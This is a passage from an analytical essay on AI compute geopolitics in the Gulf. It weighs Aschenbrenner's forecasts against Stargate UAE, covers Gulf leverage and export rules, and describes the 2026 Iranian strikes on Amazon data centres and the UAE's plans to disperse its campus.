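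Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the largest systems grows about 3.2-fold each year, so a 3 to 1 lead in hardware is worth only about one year of growth. But he also thought that secret algorithms could soon be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. On those figures, if the American side kept the algorithms secret, its effective lead would be 30 to 1 or even 300 to 1. A host that seized the chips without the models or methods would therefore be far behind.

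The Gulf has far less than a quarter of the total today. The table compares Aschenbrenner's projection for the largest single training cluster with Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate UAE, and gives computing power in H100s.

| Year | Largest training cluster, as Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 | Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW, 1 million H100s | 0 MW in November; 200 MW and about 253,000 H100s projected for December |
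| 2028 | 10 GW, 10 million H100s | 1 GW and about 2 million H100s projected for January |
| 2030 | 100 GW, 100 million H100s | No further growth planned; the full Abu Dhabi campus would have 5 GW, with no firm date |

Even if Stargate UAE meets its schedule, it would have only a fifth of the computing power that Aschenbrenner expected from the leading cluster of 2028.

Comparing shares of total capacity is closer to his example. Epoch AI's directory lists 15.7 GW at 99 sites. If all of that counts as American, which is a generous assumption, adding 1 GW in Abu Dhabi and then losing it would leave a ratio of American to seized capacity of about 16 to 1. Losing a finished 5 GW campus would leave a ratio of just over 3 to 1, which almost exactly matches his scenario, but only if nobody builds anything else in the meantime. The 5 GW may also include cooling and other overheads, which would make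 the Gulf's share smaller.

### Leverage without a seizure

A host can get concessions with a much smaller share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could give a country or bloc something like the influence of an oil exporter, if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. On the rough count above, 1 GW would be about 6%. They also list quieter methods open to any host, such as taxing the operator or requiring it to work with local partners and keep data in the country. A company that has already spent billions on a site has good reason to accept such demands.

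Of Aschenbrenner's premises, the claim that hosting gives a state leverage depends least on AGI or on a dramatic breach of trust. Its weakness is that the United States has leverage too, since the host needs new chips and model updates. Aschenbrenner thought the United States was creating the problem for itself, because Gulf rulers would have no "seat at the AGI table" if American companies hadn't offered them one.

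Gulf states can also gain influence by investing in AI companies. Aschenbrenner told Patel that American companies didn't need Gulf capital, because a firm like Microsoft could issue hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds. But in a July 2025 memo published in Wired's *Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to offer and said that it would be "substantially harder" for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without it.

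In the same memo, Amodei opposed large training clusters in the region because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military dominance. He hoped to limit the investors' leverage by taking a "purely financial investment". Unlike a state that hosts the data centre, a shareholder without control has no physical access to the weights. But a company that expects to need more Gulf money may still hesitate to offend its investors.

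### Can America build enough at home?

Aschenbrenner thought a 10 GW cluster would be "super easy" to power with gas from West Texas or Pennsylvania, since it would need only a few percent of American gas production. He considered 100 GW, over a fifth of American electricity production, "pretty doable". He thought the main obstacle was political, because technology companies had made climate commitments that ruled out gas. He said that using solar, batteries, geothermal and small nuclear reactors instead would need sweeping deregulation.

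The companies turned out to be more willing to burn gas than Aschenbrenner feared. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses gas turbines for part of its first phase, and xAI runs about 460 MW of them in Tennessee. Equipment has become the tighter limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took about five years in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007.

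On-site generation avoids the grid queue and can save a year or more, but it works best for sites of a few hundred megawatts. So the United States can probably keep building large clusters. It is much less certain that it can power a single 10 GW cluster by 2028, and calling that "super easy" was wrong.

The Gulf's advantage in speed is small, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the UAE, not counting any delays from war, and 24 months in the United States. Two months matter to investors, because the researchers' financial model puts the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100 MW American site. But the Gulf wouldn't be the only alternative if the American grid were slower, since a one-year American delay in the same model also puts Finland, Canada and India ahead of the United States.

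### Would the Gulf turn to China?

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states have the energy and money to build anyway, so if the United States refused them, they would buy from China and Washington would lose both the business and its influence over security. Naked Capitalism's *Dollar Supremacy Strategy or All-Time Grift?* (2026), a hostile account, says Washington concluded that chips were reaching China despite the controls and that China would eventually catch up, so it changed strategy and set out to lock other countries, especially rich Gulf states, into American technology. Mohammed Soliman's point about anchoring the Gulf to American technology is a more sympathetic version of the same argument.

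Aschenbrenner told Patel that the argument had "some merit". Patel pressed him on what would happen now that Gulf rulers wanted advanced AI and would not settle for a lesser version. He replied that the UAE couldn't compete alone, because it had no leading lab and the United States restricted its chip purchases. The July 2026 rule has since made his point about chip restrictions out of date.

China's chip output is the best test of the threat that the Gulf will turn to China, and at present it makes that threat look weak. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1–2% as many in 2026. If American companies sold just 2% of their output to the Gulf, China would have to export every chip it made to match them. It would be reluctant to, because it has enough land and power to use all its chips at home. In 2024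 Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of producing competitive AI chips at large scale within a few years. That hasn't happened so far, which weakens his forecast but supports his case for refusing the Gulf.

China can offer the Gulf AI models, cloud services and engineers. The Gulf could also invest in Chinese AI companies, and Beijing might value that money more than Gulf customers. The threat of the Gulf turning to China will grow as Chinese chip factories improve. Amodei expects export controls to hold China back for only a few years before it can make its own chips.

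For now, then, Washington can probably insist on strict terms without driving the Gulf states away, but that doesn't prove it should refuse to sell. Amodei argues that selling American chips to China can't make it dependent on them, because Beijing is determined to build its own industry. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable chip industry, so making them dependent is more realistic. Amodei also accepts that data centres in less democratic countries could help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them.

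### One coalition or two

Aschenbrenner wanted to offer the Gulf something short of the most powerful systems. In *The Project*, another chapter of the series, he proposed two coalitions. One, a small group of democracies, would develop superintelligence together. He modelled it on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. He wanted to bring in Britain, East Asian allies such as Japan and South Korea, and other core democratic allies, including NATO members.

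Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, as countries did with nuclear power under the Atoms for Peace programme. The democracies would also promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military potential. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the UAE could have AI products and "last-generation models".

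China's shortage of chips makes such an offer more credible, since Beijing can't easily outbid it with hardware. But some countries in the inner coalition build slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who also favour an alliance of democracies, estimate that a large data centre takes 34 months in Britain and 40 in South Korea, far longer than in the UAE. Unless those countries build faster, most of the extra capacity would have to come from the United States or faster builders such as Canada and Finland.

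Other critics reject the division. *Hawkish Nationalism vs International AI Power* (2024) argues for sharing the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some power over them, because rivals must cooperate to solve the hardest problems. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous race he predicts. A state that expects permanent exclusion has more reason to steal or seize what it can. But neither criticism makes a cluster in Abu Dhabi easier to guard, and sharing power over an AI system also means trusting more governments with it.

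The Trump administration chose a single, broader coalition. The energy newsletter MEES reported that the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Washington calls the American-led group "an economic security coalition built for the AI age". Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* defends the approach by arguing that no country has every input advanced AI requires. It also credits Pax Silica with bringing Israel and Qatar into the same framework within 48 hours.

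In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Dubach also finds that commercial deals and looser export controls run against the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner proposed giving the UAE older models and a share of the benefits, whereas the July 2026 rule allows G42 to buy the same advanced chips that American labs use.

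## Attack from outside: the Iran war and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Aschenbrenner lists three dangers: theft, seizure and leverage. Theft and seizure would both require the host government to turn on its American partners. His list doesn't include an attack by a third country, in which the host would be a victim too.

This risk depends more on geography than on the type of government. The UAE would be just as close to Iran if it were a democracy, and South Korea, which Aschenbrenner wanted in his inner coalition, is within range of North Korean missiles. If Iran destroyed a data centre, the loss would be in money and computing power. Iran wouldn't obtain a model, and the developer would still have copies elsewhere. At the published price of $30 billion for 1 GW, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be worth about $6 billion, although that capacity would equal little more than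 1% of the total in Epoch AI's directory.

### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel launched the war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated within hours by attacking all six Gulf monarchies, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper by Alexander (2026) for Rice University's Baker Institute. On the second day, an Iranian Shahed-136 drone hit an Amazon Web Services data centre in Dubai. Alexander calls this the first military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

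Alexander counts one direct hit in the UAE, but Amazon reported two in status updates collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon also reported damage in Bahrain from a drone that struck close to a third data centre. The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and started fires, and the water used to put them out ruined more equipment. Alexander points out that data centres are easy to identify from the air, and that an attacker can disable one by hitting its power supply, cooling or cables.

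Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for using the region's commercial data centres for military work.

In March the Guards also declared that sites linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets. The companies included Cisco and Oracle, both partners in Stargate UAE, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) (roughly, "Middle East war reaches AI infrastructure; UAE said to be redrawing its data centre map"). American owners and operators make it harder for the UAE to seize a cluster, but they also give Iran more reason to attack it.

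Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in an April video. The video included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Its air defences may partly protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could hit the campus. There is no public report of a strike on Stargate UAE itself.

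In July Iran attacked Bahrain again and claimed to have fired cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images support the claim that the missiles did damage, though not necessarily that they destroyed the hub. Loupia's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* (2026) reports that Bloomberg compared Iran's photographs with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites and confirmed damage at two sites, Zallaq and Askar. The Chinese financial site 中财网, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reported four strikes within a week, two on the Zallaq site and two on a Bahraini telecoms company's data centre that hosted Amazon's cloud.

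### More than six months of disruption

Amazon at first expected repairs in Bahrain to take "at least a day". It divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. But the March strikes badly impaired two of the three UAE zones at once, and Amazon designs its regions to survive the loss of only one, as *Amazon Web Services under fire* explains. By 3 March the company was telling customers to back up their data and consider moving to the United States, Europe or Asia.

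On 30 April Amazon expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's cloud. MongoDB's customers in Bahrain could not run their databases there or move them out, and those with no copy elsewhere could not recover their data.

On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. It said the same of data held only in Bahrain, where the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Amazon's update on StatusGator shows that engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones. One of those had been operating normally in early March, so the disruption in the UAE had spread since then. Most customers had resumed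 work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

### What the UAE is changing

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI building plans soon after the first attacks. On 11 September Reuters reported that, as a result, the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of one campus of ten square miles. Four of its six unnamed sources said this, and the six included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The reasoning, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, is that one enormous campus is too easy for an enemy to hit.

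The sources also described physical protection:

- underground buildings, and possibly sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data
- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete
- extra backup power and cooling

Most of the UAE is flat desert, so mountain sites would have to be in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Both are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. That may not matter much, since Iranian missiles can reach all three and solid rock gives better protection than being another hundred kilometres away.

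The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. Dispersal would therefore mainly protect the four gigawatts not yet built, and the cluster that Iran has threatened by name would remain beside the air base.

G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" but also that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. G42 could keep building the first phase on schedule while planners move the rest, so its statement doesn't contradict the report. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing. No plan appears to have been published since. In late October, EconoTimes and Zanon were still describing a single campus.

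### What dispersal would cost

Spreading the data centres across several sites limits how much the UAE can lose in one attack. If all 5 GW relied on one substation, a single hit could stop everything, whereas with ten 500 MW sites, each with its own power supply, the same hit would stop a tenth. A drone is unlikely to destroy a campus of 26 square kilometres, so much of the benefit comes from separating the power, cooling and cable connections. The UAE could get some of that benefit on a single campus by duplicating those connections.

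Distance between sites may not be enough to protect them. Amazon had already divided its systems in Bahrain into separate zones, and Iran damaged several of them. The UAE is much larger, but all of it is within Iran's range. An attacker would need more weapons to disable ten sites than one, but the UAE would also have to divide its interceptors among them.

A plan that uses more sites to protect the chips from Iran could also make the models easier for an insider or the host government to steal. Every site that runs an advanced model needs a copy of its weights, along with guards and trusted technicians. American export inspectors would have more buildings to check.

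The loss of performance depends on the task. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, thousands of chips must repeatedly combine their results. Chips in one building can exchange data in microseconds, but a signal takes about a millisecond to travel the roughly 200 km from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah through optical fibre. Links over that distance also usually carry far less data than those inside a cluster. Developers can reduce the problem by making sites exchange results less often, but that complicates training and can make it less efficient.

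| Use | Effect of splitting the cluster | If one site fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running finished models for customers | Small, because each site can hold its own copy | Other sites can take over if they have spare capacity |
| Reinforcement learning | Moderate, because sites can make attempts separately but must share results and updated weights | Training slows down |
| Pretraining one very large model | Large, because the chips exchange data constantly | Training may stop until engineers restart it from a saved copy |
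| Storing government data | Small | The data is lost unless another site has a copy |

Dispersing the campus would least affect work that runs finished models, which is most of what OpenAI has described for the UAE. It would matter more if a developer wanted to use the full 5 GW for one training run. The first gigawatt is likely to stay together, so a developer could still train a large model there, on the site Iran has already threatened.

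Amazon's customers recovered by moving their workloads abroad, but a ministry may have to keep its data in the UAE. It would then benefit more from several protected sites within the country than from a backup in Europe that it can't legally use.

Protected buildings also need working connections to the outside world. Alexander notes that in 2024 a ship attacked by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, cut three internet cables in the Red Sea with its anchor as it sank. The Iran war has also delayed new cables. A training run could continue for a while with poor international connections, but G42 needs good ones to sell AI services abroad.

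### Two readings of the war

Alexander had finished a broadly optimistic paper just before the war, and he kept its conclusion afterwards. He argues that the Gulf still has cheap electricity, large reserves of capital and governments that can decide quickly. Its sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, far more than the wealthier states are likely to lose in revenue. When he wrote in April, no Gulf state had announced that it was cancelling a domestic AI project. Three weeks into the war, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX confirmed that it was joining a funding round for OpenAI.

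Daniel Benaim, a former American official now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long sold themselves as safe havens. Alexander accepted that their reputation had suffered. He thought confidence could return quickly after a credible peace, but that repeated rounds of bombing could harm it for years and raise the cost of insurance.

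By September events looked more like Alexander's pessimistic case. Iran and the United States had exchanged new strikes, according to الاقتصادية. Ghobari and Abdallah (2026), in *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves*, also reported new attacks on Saudi Arabia and on ships in the Gulf. Alexander had suggested that Saudi Arabia could benefit from being farther from Iran, and that the data centre planned at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, was the best placed. But in September the cost of insuring an oil tanker from the kingdom's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks, according to Saul (2026), in *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*. Tankers and data centres face different dangers, so this doesn't refute Alexander's view of Oxagon, but insurers no longer treat that coast as safe.

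There is little evidence about insurance for the data centres themselves. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the broker Howden found war and other risks building up across the industry in ways that individual insurance programmes don't capture. That finding isn't specific to the Gulf. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that negotiators of the region's data centre deals are looking harder at force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events such as war. For Stargate UAE, such a clause could decide whether OpenAI has to keep paying for a cluster that Iran has put out of action.

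Investors have mostly stayed. MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever, and Humain is still seeking outside money. A managing director at FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data centre operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred. Some foreign investors were continuing at nearly the same pace, while others were waiting. Khazna said in September that it had seen no drop in customer demand or confidence, though it needs to attract tenants and would be unlikely to say otherwise.

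American partners also say publicly that they are continuing. Amazon, which told its customers to consider leaving the region, has promised up to 50 MW for a Saudi AI zone by 2028. In September Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open in November. OpenAI has cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad but says it is making good progress in the UAE.

These decisions fit Alexander's reading better than a collapse in confidence, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because companies that have already spent billions on a site have good reason to finish it. They also need Gulf investment, so withdrawing publicly would be expensive. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, expects the big cloud companies to hedge by spreading their data centres differently around the world. He warns that without their long-term commitments, the Gulf could end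 up with expensive buildings without servers.

The redesign could also use up the two-month lead in building speed that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for the UAE, because new sites, tunnels and air defences could easily take longer than that.
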